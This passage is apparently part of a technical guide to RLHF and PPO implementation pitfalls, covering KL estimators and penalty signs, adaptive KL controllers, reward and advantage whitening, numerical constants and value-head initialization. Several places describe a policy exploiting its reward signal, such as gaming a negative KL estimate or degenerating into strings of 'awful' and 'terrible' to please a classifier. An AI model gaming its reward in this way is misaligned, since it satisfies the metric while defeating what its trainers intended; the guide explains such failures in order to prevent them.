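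The $k_3$ values look normal throughout. Because $k_3$ can't be negative, logging only $k_3$ would miss all of these faults. It is better to log both $k_1$ and $k_3$ because their averages should agree. They differ by the average of $u - 1$, which is zero if the sampling is right. With greedy decoding, the gap is 0.2. The comparison needs a reasonably large batch, since a single large $u$ can also cause a gap.

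A negative KL estimate distorts the reward as well as the log, because the reward includes the same numbers. With greedy decoding, $\beta = 0.1$ and 20 tokens like the one in the example, the KL penalty term adds 0.36 to the reward. The policy can increase its reward by lowering the probability of its most likely tokens while greedy decoding still selects them every time, so the estimate falls further during training.

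In their 2023 reproduction, Huang and colleagues instead suspect that PyTorch's Adam takes large early steps that inflate the penalty, and that training then focuses on reducing it, which makes the KL negative. This can't be the full explanation, because true KL can't fall below zero. A persistently negative average estimate still requires a mismatch between sampling and scoring.

The appendix of *SeRL* (2025), a paper on a self-play training method, contains a published counterpart to the last row of the table. It prints $k_1$ as minus the log of policy over reference, and $k_3$ with the same inverted ratio. On samples from the policy, the first formula averages to minus the KL. The second averages to 0.036 in the example and is always positive, so a student who copied it could not tell from the log that the ratio is inverted.

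### The sign of the penalty

With the right estimate, the program can still add the penalty where it should subtract it, as happens to anyone who copies the formula without a minus sign from the 2023 post by Huang and colleagues. The post's example has log-ratios of −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351 for the three response tokens and a score of 0.4. With $\beta = 0.15$, the coefficient that the post gives for these tasks, the rewards are:

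| | "," | " he" | " would" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | −0.050 | −0.006 | 0.495 | 0.439 |
| With the minus sign | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.305 | 0.361 |

The error is almost certainly only in the text. Ziegler and colleagues subtract the penalty in their objective, and the reproduction's learning curves closely match those of OpenAI's program. The curves would be very unlikely to match if one program rewarded drift instead of penalizing it.

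Sources also define the same quantity with different signs. Hugging Face describes `objective/non_score_reward` as basically $\beta$ times the KL, and the total reward as the score minus that number. The 2023 post adds a quantity of the same name to the score. Either convention works when used consistently, but combining the definition from one source with the reward formula from the other reverses the penalty. A penalty in the loss can also end up with the wrong sign. The published student code for the movie exercise subtracts the penalty because it maximizes an objective, while a program that minimizes a loss has to add it.

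If the KL penalty has the wrong sign, the KL climbs steeply and the total reward climbs with it, so the run looks excellent to anyone watching only the total reward. A direct test is to load a checkpoint that has already drifted from the reference model, set all scores to zero and train for a few rounds; the KL should fall if the sign is correct.

### Which KL, and per what?

A KL of 0.3 can mean that the policy has hardly moved or that it has moved a long way, depending on whether the figure is per response or per token. Hugging Face's trainer sums the per-token values over each response and then averages over responses, while the student code averages over tokens. For 20-token responses, a KL of 0.3 per token is 6 per response.

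The difference affects training if the program subtracts the per-token mean from the score. In the "fun to watch" example, this changes the total reward from 0.85 to 0.883. For a 20-token response, $\beta = 0.1$ then has the same effect as 0.005 with the sum, and the penalty doesn't grow with length if the rate of drift stays the same. Coefficients from papers only make sense alongside their units and the scale of the scores.

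PPO programs log a second KL, between the current policy and the one that produced the rollout. It measures how large the latest updates were and starts again from zero with every rollout, while the KL to the reference policy accumulates over the whole run. The metric names don't clearly distinguish the two. In Hugging Face's trainer, `objective/kl` is the KL to the reference policy and `policy/approxkl_avg` is the KL to the old policy. In verl, `ppo_kl` is the KL to the old policy. A student who mistakes it for the KL to the reference policy may see 0.01 throughout a run in which the policy has drifted far from the reference.

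The student code contains another variant of the problem. One function computes the exact KL, multiplies it by the coefficient and returns the product, and the training loop stores that product under the name "kl":

```python
return kl_coef * kl_div.mean()
...
self.current_metrics['kl'] = kl_penalty.item()
```

This doesn't affect training, because the objective uses the KL multiplied by the coefficient. But the student compared runs with coefficients from 0.5 to 2.5, and the logged values aren't comparable between them because they include the coefficient. A logged value of 0.05 means a KL of 0.02 per token at a coefficient of 2.5, but 0.1 per token at a coefficient of 0.5.

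The early-stopping rule used the same number, so a weaker penalty also loosened the safety limit. With a threshold of 0.075, the rule would stop a run with coefficient 1.0 at a KL of 0.075 per token but let a run with coefficient 0.5 reach 0.15. The run with coefficient 0.5 ended after 90 rounds because its reward was high enough, not because of the KL, and by then its negative reviews had turned into strings of "awful", "terrible" and "bad". The student concluded that the coefficient had been too low and the stopping rule too lenient. Both may be true, but the rule was lenient partly because the logged KL had already been multiplied by the coefficient.

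The error also distorts a comparison that puzzled the student. Runs with a tighter limit on the gradient norm logged a higher "KL" than an earlier run, even though the tighter limit was meant to make updates smaller. Those runs also used a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 1.0, so the true KL had risen by even more than the graph showed. The weaker penalty is an obvious possible cause of the rise.

Logging the per-response KL, the coefficient and their product under separate names prevents this. The student's later version computes the unmultiplied KL separately because the next component needs it.

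### The adaptive coefficient

The right $\beta$ is hard to guess, so Ziegler and colleagues chose a target for the KL instead and let a controller adjust $\beta$ after every rollout:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\left(1 + \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\text{target}} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right)\frac{n}{\text{horizon}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses in the rollout, and a larger horizon makes $\beta$ change more slowly. For the style tasks, Huang and colleagues list an initial $\beta$ of 0.15, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000.

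Suppose a rollout of 1,024 responses has a KL of 9. The relative error is 9/6 − 1 = 0.5, which the clip limits to 0.2. The multiplier is 1 + 0.2 × 0.1024 = 1.0205, so $\beta$ rises from 0.15 to 0.1531. In the first round, when the KL is zero, the error is −1, which the clip limits to −0.2, and $\beta$ falls to 0.1469. Because of the clip, $\beta$ needs about 34 rounds to double or halve.

With the same settings but 128 responses per rollout, the controller adjusts $\beta$ much more slowly. Over 200 rounds, $\beta$ can only move between about 0.09 and 0.25. Setting the horizon to 1,250 restores the original speed. If the program passes 1 for $n$, as though $n$ counted updates, $\beta$ changes by at most 0.4% over 200 rounds and is effectively fixed.

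Errors in the units do more damage here than in a log, because the controller uses the KL to adjust $\beta$. Suppose a policy is exactly on target, with a KL of 6 summed over 24 tokens. If the program passes the mean per token, the controller receives 0.25 and lowers $\beta$ by 2% per round, as if the policy were far too close to the reference policy. After 100 rounds $\beta$ is 0.019, and after 300 it is 0.0003. The penalty is then too weak to keep the policy from drifting away from the reference policy, and the controller will not raise $\beta$ until the KL exceeds 6 per token.

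Giving the controller the KL to the old policy has the same effect. The 2023 post can lead readers to make this mistake because it says that the controller uses the divergence between the current policy and "the previous policy", when it should be the reference policy. PyTorch's documentation for its version of the controller specifies the KL between the newest policy and the initial one, and the formula in *Lecture 10* of Lambert's RLHF Book course also compares the policy with the reference. The sign of either error is that $\beta$ keeps falling by the same percentage in every round long after the KL has started to rise.

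Even a correct controller makes a run harder to interpret, because the total reward contains $\beta$ and can rise because $\beta$ fell. Hugging Face's advice that the total reward should keep going up applies to a fixed coefficient. In the student's run with a controller, which trained GPT-2 to write negative reviews, the coefficient reached a low of 0.76 in round 46 and then climbed. Between rounds 61 and 79, the average score dropped to 0.49 as positive reviews returned. GPT-2 leaned toward positive reviews before this training, so the growing penalty may well have pulled the policy back toward them, although one run isn't enough to establish that.

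The RLHF Book lecture reports that TRL deleted its KL controller in a rewrite after release 0.11.4, and that current practice is to use a small fixed $\beta$ or, often when training on tasks with checkable answers, no KL term. A student is better off starting with a fixed $\beta$ and trying two or three values, because an error in measuring the KL then can't also change $\beta$.

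## The scale of the reward: normalization and whitening

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to the score, so rescaling only the score changes that relative weight even if $\beta$ stays the same. RLHF programs adjust the size of the reward in five ways, which are easy to confuse because each one subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, or does both.

| Operation | Formula | Source of the mean and standard deviation | Place in the program |
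|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and bias (2019) | $r' = g\,r + b$ | Scores of the reference policy's responses | Once per reward model, before PPO uses it |
| Shift (2020) | $r' = r - \bar r_{\text{ref}}$ | Scores of human-written reference texts | Once, after reward model training |
| Score normalization | $r' = (r - \hat\mu)/s$ | Scores in the current rollout | Every rollout, before the KL penalty |
| Reward whitening | $r_t' = (r_t - \mu)/\sigma + \mu$ | All per-token rewards, penalty included | After the KL penalty, before GAE |
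| Advantage whitening | $A_t' = (A_t - \bar A)/\sigma_A$ | All per-token advantages | After GAE, before the policy loss |

A program can use several of these at once. OpenAI's 2019 code used the gain and bias, reward whitening and advantage whitening.

### Adjustments made once

A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point. Its loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A difference of 1, however, corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response.

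*Learning to summarize from human feedback* only shifted the reward scores, so that human-written summaries averaged 0. Huang and colleagues did the same in 2024 by changing the bias of the reward model's last layer. A shift doesn't change the spread of the scores. On validation data, the scores had standard deviations of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91 for their 1-, 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter reward models. Because Huang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ for all three, the KL penalty was about 40% stronger relative to this spread for the 2.8-billion-parameter model than for the largest.

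Ziegler and colleagues also normalized the reward. They scored responses from the reference policy, measured the mean $\mu_D$ and standard deviation $\sigma_D$ of the scores, and set $g = 1/\sigma_D$ and $b = -g\mu_D$. If the scores average −3 with a standard deviation of 2, then $g$ is 0.5, $b$ is 1.5, and a raw score of −1 becomes 1.0. In the runs that collected new labels during PPO, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random output layer. Without normalization, the reward's scale could have changed after every retraining, and the effect of a given $\beta$ would have changed with it.

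Changing the zero point doesn't affect which policy is best, because every response receives exactly one score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes earlier work as giving rewards a mean of zero for every prompt. This is stricter than the 2019 average over prompts, but it also leaves the best policy unchanged. The zero point matters, however, if the program also uses a fixed number on the same scale, such as the −1 for unfinished responses, or if it later whitens the rewards.

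### Normalizing each batch of scores

Many programs instead compute the mean and standard deviation from the scores in the current rollout. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives the usual reason for normalizing: adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking of responses, but it can increase the variance of the gradients and make training unstable. The paper traces the practice to Ziegler and colleagues (2019), who kept the statistics fixed between retrainings of the reward model and so avoided a side effect of recomputing them for every rollout.

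Let $\ell$ be the log-ratio of policy to reference policy, summed over the response. If the program divides only the score by $s$, the total reward, apart from a constant, is

$$\frac{r}{s} - \beta\,\ell = \frac{1}{s}\left(r - \beta s\,\ell\right)$$

The factor $1/s$ in front doesn't change which policy is best. The program therefore trains as if the coefficient were $\beta s$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the movie exercise might go like this:

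| Stage | Average score | $s$ | Effective coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Middle | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Late | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

At $s = 0.1$, the penalty is ten times weaker relative to the score than the student intended. It weakens further as the scores converge, which is when the policy has the most to gain from exploiting the classifier. This effectively lowers $\beta$, even though its setting hasn't changed. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a low $\beta$ lets a policy search aggressively for rare high rewards at the risk of instability.

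The best policy for a fixed KL coefficient $\beta$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. Take two reviews that the reference policy considers equally likely, with scores of 0.95 and 0.85. The best policy writes the higher-scoring review 2.7 times as often as the other when the coefficient is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when it is 0.01.

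Batch normalization also weakens the limit that a bounded score places on KL. If the score is a probability and the reference policy averages 0.6, another policy can gain at most 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, any policy with a KL above 4 per response therefore has a lower total reward than the reference policy. Dividing the scores by a batch standard deviation of $s = 0.1$ raises that limit to 40.

If $s$ is greater than 1, the penalty becomes stronger instead. Fixed penalties for unfinished responses can also make $s$ change abruptly. If 5% of responses receive −1 and the rest score around 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05, $s$ is about 0.4. Once the policy learns to finish every response, $s$ falls to 0.05 and the effective coefficient drops to an eighth of its earlier value.

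Dividing the score by a constant measured once on the reference policy's responses changes the scale safely, provided $\beta$ is chosen for that scale. Another option is to divide the score and the penalty by the same number, which preserves their ratio. In either case, the log should contain the raw scores, because scores normalized within each batch average zero in every rollout, whether or not the policy is improving.

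### Whitening every token's reward

Reward whitening comes after the KL penalty, so it scales the score and the penalty together. A short version of the 2019 function looks like this:

```python
def whiten(x, shift_mean=True):
    m, v = x.mean(), x.var(unbiased=False)
    out = (x - m) * torch.rsqrt(v + 1e-8)
    return out if shift_mean else out + m
```

OpenAI's program called the whitening function with `shift_mean=False` for rewards and `shift_mean=True` for advantages. The argument's name is confusing because `False` adds the mean back. The 2023 post by Huang and colleagues reverses the two settings in its description, which contradicts the code printed below it, and their 2024 paper repeats the sentence. A student who writes the function from that description will remove the mean from the rewards and keep it in the advantages.

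Multiplying by `torch.rsqrt` is correct because it returns one over the square root. A reader's comment under the post suggests dividing by it instead. With a standard deviation of 0.3, division would turn a deviation of 0.9 into 0.27 instead of 3.

Whitening that keeps the mean still adds a constant to every token:

$$\frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{r_t}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

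Suppose a batch has ten tokens, nine with a reward of 0 and the last with a reward of 1. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Operation | Each zero becomes | The one becomes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by $\sigma$ only | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Whiten, keep the mean | −0.23 | 3.10 | 1 |
| Whiten, remove the mean | −0.33 | 3.00 | 0 |

Keeping the mean also keeps the sum. Dividing by $\sigma$ raises the last reward from 1 to 3.33, so the extra 2.33 must be subtracted evenly across the ten tokens, 0.233 from each. On the original scale of the score, this is a penalty of $\mu(1-\sigma) = 0.07$ per token.

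When every response has the same number of tokens, as in OpenAI's style tasks and the movie exercise, this penalty is the same for all of them and doesn't affect what the policy should write. In summarization, the policy can avoid part of the penalty by stopping earlier. With $\sigma$ below 1, each token adds a penalty if the mean reward is positive and a bonus if it is negative.

### Why whitened summaries came out shorter

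In 2024, Huang and colleagues trained summarization models with and without reward whitening. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred these summaries to human-written ones less often than it did those from the models trained without it. Among summaries of similar relative length, the two sets of models did about equally well. Huang and colleagues don't explain why the summaries became shorter.

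The per-token penalty is a plausible explanation, but no published experiment has tested it. Suppose 30-token summaries have an average score of 2.9 with a standard deviation of 1.9, and ignore the small KL terms. Then $\mu$ is about 0.097 and $\sigma$ about 0.63, so each token incurs a penalty of 0.036 points and a summary that is ten tokens shorter gains 0.36. This would push the policy modestly but steadily toward shorter summaries.

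Scores may be negative early in training; one summary from the fine-tuned model scored −3.4. If the average were that low, each token would earn a bonus of about 0.034, so under this explanation summaries should first grow longer, then become shorter as scores turn positive. The explanation also requires that the program not add the constant to the padding, since otherwise short responses would be penalized for their unused columns too. The simplest test is to repeat the runs with rewards divided by $\sigma$ and no constant added. If the summaries are still short, something else is responsible.

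The lower win rate may not mean the summaries were worse for their length. Huang and colleagues found that longer summaries won more often, and they leave open whether GPT-3.5 favors length or longer summaries are better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, controlling for length also lowered people's preference for the trained models' summaries by about 5 percentage points. The 2024 paper lists reward whitening as optional, and a student whose responses vary in length has good reason to leave it off.

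### Whitening the advantages

Subtracting the mean from the advantages is much safer than subtracting it from the rewards. A constant added to each token's reward accumulates over the remaining tokens, so it changes the value of stopping. Adding a constant to the advantages doesn't change the expected gradient on fresh samples from the policy, because the gradient of each token's log-probability averages to zero over those samples.

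Lambert recommends advantage whitening because it keeps gradients at a similar size from batch to batch. Whitening is also common. The 2024 reproduction uses it, as do *OpenRLHF* (2024), a framework for large-scale training, and *VinePPO* (2024), a study of PPO on reasoning tasks.

Advantage whitening largely removes the effect of the reward's overall scale on the policy loss, but not on the value loss. If every reward and value prediction becomes ten times larger, the whitened advantages stay the same while the value head's squared errors grow a hundredfold. If the policy and value head share a network, the value loss can then dominate the updates even though the policy loss looks normal.

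The effect of whitening also depends on where the KL penalty is placed. When the penalty is in the reward, whitening scales it along with the score. When it is a separate term in the loss, whitening divides only the advantages by $\sigma_A$, so the effective coefficient becomes $\beta\sigma_A$, which is the same problem as with batch-normalized scores. Lambert points out that putting the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does, keeps it from interfering with advantage estimation. However, the strength of the penalty then depends on the spread of the advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group of responses to the same prompt, so the effective coefficient differs from prompt to prompt. The published student code for the movie exercise also whitens its advantages and has the penalty in the loss.

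An easily missed mistake is to whiten each response separately, by taking the mean over the token dimension. This gives every response, good or bad, an average advantage of zero, which removes most of the information about which response was better. In the "fun to watch" example, the advantages were 0.234, 0.184 and 0.13, all positive. Whitened on their own, they become 1.21, 0.03 and −1.24, so the update lowers the probability of "watch" in a good review. The mean and standard deviation should cover all real tokens in the batch.

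Small batches cause a milder version of this. The estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 27% with 8 independent, normally distributed values, and by about 6% with 128. When a batch is split across several GPUs, OpenRLHF computes the statistics over the whole batch. The 2019 code whitened each minibatch separately, but in the 2023 reproduction one minibatch held the entire rollout, so whitening the minibatch was the same as whitening the rollout.

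### Unreliable standard deviations

PyTorch's `var` and `std` divide by $N-1$ by default (the unbiased variance), whereas the TensorFlow function in OpenAI's code divides by $N$ (the biased variance). In an example from Huang and colleagues with nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0, whitening with the mean kept turns the smallest reward into 0.051 with $N$ and 0.139 with $N-1$. The difference matters when trying to match another program's numbers exactly. The two standard deviations differ by 0.02% for 2,560 tokens and by 15% for a group of four. For a single value, the unbiased version returns NaN.

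Standard deviations near zero are more dangerous. If all scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, and Lambert lists the resulting NaN advantages among the silent bugs of GRPO. Programs prevent this with a small constant, but its size and position matter. Suppose the scores differ only by noise, with a standard deviation of 0.00001:

- Adding $10^{-8}$ to the variance, as OpenAI's code did, gives normalized scores a standard deviation of 0.10.
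- Adding $10^{-8}$ to the standard deviation gives 1.00, so the noise becomes a full-strength training signal.
- Adding $10^{-4}$ to the standard deviation, as Lambert's GRPO code does, gives 0.09.

The constant can also round to zero. The student code runs its sentiment classifier and normalizes the scores in FP16. The smallest positive FP16 number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so an added $10^{-8}$ becomes zero and identical scores would produce NaN. FP16 values between 0.5 and 1 are also about 0.0005 apart, so when nearly all reviews score above 0.99, rounding may account for much of the spread that normalization enlarges. Calling `.float()` on the scores before normalizing them keeps the constant from rounding to zero, and running the classifier in 32-bit also avoids the rounding in the scores.

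### Reward clipping and the 2023 experiments

Some programs also clip normalized scores to a fixed range, so that one extreme score can't dominate an update. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested combinations of reward scaling, normalization and clipping on a model with 7 billion parameters. Two setups converged. One scaled the rewards and clipped the value loss. The other normalized and clipped both the rewards and the advantages, and left the value loss unchanged. Changes to the advantages and the value loss interfered with each other, and the paper recommends against combining them.

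It also gives a reason to clip scores. On a fixed set of validation prompts, the distribution of scores stayed the same while training was stable, then developed a long tail after the policy collapsed into a pattern that the reward model overrated. Clipping limits the damage from such outliers, but if it comes after normalization, they have already distorted $s$. Among 128 scores with a standard deviation of 1, one outlier 20 points above the rest raises $s$ to about 2 and halves the normalized differences between the others. Clipping also gives every response above the limit the same reward, so training no longer favors the better ones.

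These experiments are of limited use as a guide to current practice. They covered one model size, aimed at stability more than final quality, and judged many settings by training curves, although the paper warns that the reward score is an unreliable guide to RLHF performance. Later work hasn't settled on a single practice. OpenRLHF normalizes rewards, while VinePPO follows *Unpacking DPO and PPO* in not normalizing its rewards of 0 and 1, because their scale is already well defined. The same argument applies to a classifier that returns probabilities, so the movie exercise needs advantage whitening at most.

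### Probability or log odds

The score from a sentiment classifier can be its probability $p$, as in the movie exercise, or its log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as in the test by Ziegler and colleagues.

| Probability of "positive" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 6.91 |

Going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.09 to the probability but 2.4 to the log odds. A policy rewarded with probabilities therefore has little to gain once a review is clearly positive, while one rewarded with log odds keeps gaining from more extreme text, and only the KL penalty limits this. Log odds also separate a review at 0.001 from one at 0.01, which can help if the untrained policy almost never produces the desired sentiment.

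No single change to $\beta$ makes a log-odds reward equivalent to a probability reward, because the required factor depends on $p$. Around $p = 0.5$, a small change in log odds is four times as large as the change in probability, so $\beta$ would have to be four times as large with log odds. Around $p = 0.99$, the factor is about 100. Ziegler and colleagues partly avoided the problem in their sentiment test by targeting a KL of 8 and letting the controller adjust $\beta$.

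When a classifier has two outputs, the log odds of "positive" are the positive output minus the negative one. For the sentence "I hate this.", the DistilBERT model described earlier gave 3.95 for negative and −3.14 for positive, so the log odds are −7.09. Another mistake is to treat the positive output alone, −3.14, as the log odds. Adding the same number to both outputs would change that value without changing the classifier's prediction.

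### A value head that drifted upward

The student whose code appears above reported in 2025 that after reward whitening was added, the value head's predictions drifted upward and the reviews became more repetitive. The student attributed this to the whitened rewards keeping their positive mean, which the value targets then carry back through the response.

The published code contradicts this. It whitens the scores, one per response, with `shift_mean=True`, which removes the mean. The normalized scores therefore average zero in every rollout, and the value predictions should settle near zero, as they did in an earlier run. The argument name may have caused the mistake, since the description in the 2023 post suggests that `True` keeps the mean.

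A comment in the code adds that the new function matches the normalization used before. If so, the whitening run repeated the earlier calculation, and whitening can't have caused the drift. Several other causes are possible:

- The run may have used different settings from the published code, either keeping the mean or skipping normalization. The values should then rise with the average score and level off there, which would be correct learning.
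- The logged average may include positions that have no value target, such as the one after the last token. Predictions there can drift without affecting the advantages. The published code leaves out the logging, so it doesn't rule this out.
- The value predictions may really have drifted. The student computed each target from the next prediction, so only the last token's target contained a score, and the overall level of the predictions was only loosely tied to the scores.

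Logging the mean of the scores that enter the advantage calculation would test the student's explanation. If the mean is zero, the explanation is wrong. The next step would be to plot value predictions at response positions only, using several random seeds for each of three settings. The predictions should settle near 0 with the mean removed. With the mean kept or with raw scores, they should approach the average score, which can't exceed 1. Predictions that keep rising past 1 in any setting would point to a fault in how the value head learns.

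## The value head and the advantages

In a DeepLearning.AI forum thread, *Models cofigurations for RLHF*, a learner asks whether the model "with value head" in a course lab is the model in training, the reference model or the classifier, and why it has a value head. It is the model in training (the policy), with one extra output that predicts the remaining reward. If that prediction is wrong, the program still runs but credits the wrong tokens.

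### What an untrained value head does to the first updates

Take a response of $T$ tokens with a single score $r$ on the last one, and ignore the small KL terms. With $\gamma = 1$, the GAE sum can be rearranged into

$$A_t = \underbrace{\lambda^{T-t}\, r + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\, V(s_{t+k})}_{\text{value target } G_t} \;-\; V(s_t)$$

The weights inside the bracket add up to 1, so the target is a weighted average of the real score and the value head's predictions at later tokens. At the first of 20 tokens, with $\lambda = 0.95$, the score has 38% of the weight and the predictions have 62%.

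An error in $V(s_t)$ only adds noise, because $V(s_t)$ is fixed before the policy picks token $t$ and the error shifts the advantage of every possible token equally. Errors in later value predictions can favor the wrong token, because those predictions depend on which token the policy picked. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that using an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. However, their final expression still contains the later predictions, so the claim holds in general only at $\lambda = 1$.

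The noise can be large. Suppose scores in the movie exercise have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the untrained head outputs random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The last token's advantage is the score minus one of those numbers, so the score accounts for only 8% of its variance. The program would need about 12 times as many responses to estimate the gradient as well as it could without the noise. Advantage whitening doesn't help, because it rescales the noise along with the signal.

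If the value head outputs the same number $c$ at every token, all the one-step errors before the last token are zero, and the advantage is $\lambda^{T-t}(r - c)$. With $c = 5$ and an average score of 0.6, advantages average −4.4 at the last of 20 tokens and −1.7 at the first. Whitening removes the overall mean but not this trend across positions, which makes the advantages vary about four times as much as differences between scores do.

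A value head that outputs zero is the mildest case, but it still biases the policy if responses can end early. With zero values, the advantage is $\lambda^{T-t} r$, so at $\lambda = 0.95$ a positive score counts in full for an EOS token and 60% for a token ten places before the end. Until the value head has learned something, the policy has a slight incentive to stop early when scores are positive and to continue when they are negative.

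### Choosing the starting weights

The size of the first predictions depends on the value head's initial weights and the hidden state they multiply. The table is for a linear head applied to a hidden state of 768 numbers with variance 1, which is roughly what GPT-2 small's final layer norm produces before its learned scaling.

| Starting weights | Standard deviation of a weight | Typical size of the first predictions |
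|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Normal, $1/(d+1)$ | 0.0013 | 0.04 |
| PyTorch's default for a linear layer | 0.021 | 0.58 |
| Normal, $1/\sqrt{d+1}$ | 0.036 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal, gain 1 | 0.036 | 1.0 |

Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2019 code initialized the value head's weights to zero and the reward head's weights randomly, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. The two heads have the same shape, so it is easy to use the reward head's initialization for both. The value head's random outputs then affect the first policy update, whereas a reward head is trained before its scores are used.

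*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives the reward head's initial distribution as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, which both reproductions call a typo for $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. But the second number in that notation is usually the variance, and a variance of $1/(d+1)$ is a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, so the paper and the code probably agree. Passing $1/(d+1)$ to PyTorch as the standard deviation makes the initial weights 28 times smaller, which is better for a value head.

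In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) chose that smaller value deliberately. They trained a separate 35-billion-parameter value model on mathematics and science problems scored 1 or −1, and compared four starting points over 342 gradient steps. Their hidden size $H$ is 2,048.

| Standard deviation of the starting weights | Value loss, first 20 steps | Value loss, last 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
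| 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| $0.1/(H+1)$ | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| $1/(H+1)$, about 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

The three small settings perform almost equally well. The largest setting does much worse at the start but only slightly worse by the end. Even that setting is less than half of $1/\sqrt{H+1}$, an untested value. A good start therefore matters mostly for programs that update the policy right away, as most student programs do.

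In a shared network, starting the value head's weights at zero also keeps the value loss from changing the policy's weights in the first update. For a linear head with weights $w$, hidden state $h$ and error $e$, the value loss passes a gradient of $e\,h$ to the head and $e\,w$ to the rest of the network. When $w = 0$, the second gradient is zero, but the head can still learn. In a head with two layers, only the last layer should start at zero. If both do, the ReLU between them outputs zero, no gradient reaches either weight matrix, and the head can only learn a constant.

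The student whose runs appear in earlier sections used a two-layer value head and switched its initialization from PyTorch's default to orthogonal. Nearly all the curves looked the same, and the run again ended after about 120 rounds. The one difference was that the value predictions settled quickly near 0, the right level for that program's normalized scores, compared with 0.15 in the earlier run.

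This is weak evidence for orthogonal weights because it comes from one run of each kind, and the orthogonal run seems to have used learning rates 20% lower than the run it was compared with. Smaller initial errors can't explain any benefit, since the orthogonal setting makes this head's first predictions about twice as large as the default does (roughly 0.5 against 0.24). The matching reward curves are more useful, because they indicate that the choice among reasonable initializations probably doesn't decide whether training works in a short sentiment exercise.

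### Starting from the reward model

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization work and the 2024 reproduction, the value model started as a copy of the whole reward model, including its head. The reward model has already been trained to recognize good summaries, so its knowledge should carry over. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work to say that this initialization can greatly improve the first gradients to the policy, but they don't test it themselves.

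The trouble is that such a reward model's outputs before EOS are meaningless, as in the summary ending in "leave me alone?". If a new value model starts with those outputs and the score is 0.65, GAE computes the following, with $\lambda = 0.95$:

| Token | " me" | " alone" | "?" | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the token | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 |
| One-step error | 0.70 | 2.10 | 2.07 | 0.41 |
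| Advantage | 4.91 | 4.44 | 2.46 | 0.41 |

When the value head's outputs rise toward the end of a response, that rise alone biases the advantages upward, most of all for the earliest tokens. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. The solutions became much shorter, and accuracy fell. Plain PPO ended at 5.6% on the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, while PPO with a value model trained in advance and a separate $\lambda$ for its targets reached 41.9%.

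Two earlier studies of ordinary RLHF found smaller differences. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) compared initializing the value model from the reward model with initializing it from the fine-tuned language model. Starting from the reward model gave a higher value loss in the first few iterations, but after about 20 iterations the loss was consistently lower and the policy earned higher rewards. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found that both initializations converged to similar results.

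Response length probably explains much of the disagreement. The bias accumulates along the response, and the mathematics solutions ran to thousands of tokens. An answer-checking program also scored those solutions, rather than the reward model that supplied the starting weights. No KL penalty kept the policy in place while the value model recovered. For 50-token summaries, starting from the reward model is a reasonable choice, especially with some warm-up. That isn't possible in the movie exercise, because DistilBERT attends in both directions and can't predict values token by token, so a new head with zero weights is the natural choice there.

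### Warming up the value head

Warm-up means first training only the value model, on responses from the frozen policy. InternLM2's developers used 50 iterations. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which starts its value model from fine-tuned weights with a new head, uses 30 steps. Yuan and colleagues compared three warm-up lengths and measured accuracy after 100 steps of PPO. Accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of warm-up, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect overfitting in the 150-step warm-up. The value loss fell quickly at first, as the predictions reached the right range, and then slowly, as the model learned which tokens help. If warm-up stops after the quick drop, the model misses that later learning.

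*VAPO* (2025) adopted the same procedure. Both papers say to train until the value loss and the explained variance are low, but the explained variance should be high. It is defined as $1 - \mathrm{Var}(G - V)/\mathrm{Var}(G)$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant prediction. It can't be high at every token, though. In the movie exercise, every response starts from the same prompt, so the value head can't distinguish good responses from bad ones at the first token, and the explained variance there should be about 0.

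When the policy and value head share a network, a value warm-up that updates all parameters changes the text the policy generates before PPO begins, even without a policy loss. The optimizer should update only the value head during warm-up. If the head is linear, this is ordinary linear regression on stored hidden states and takes seconds.

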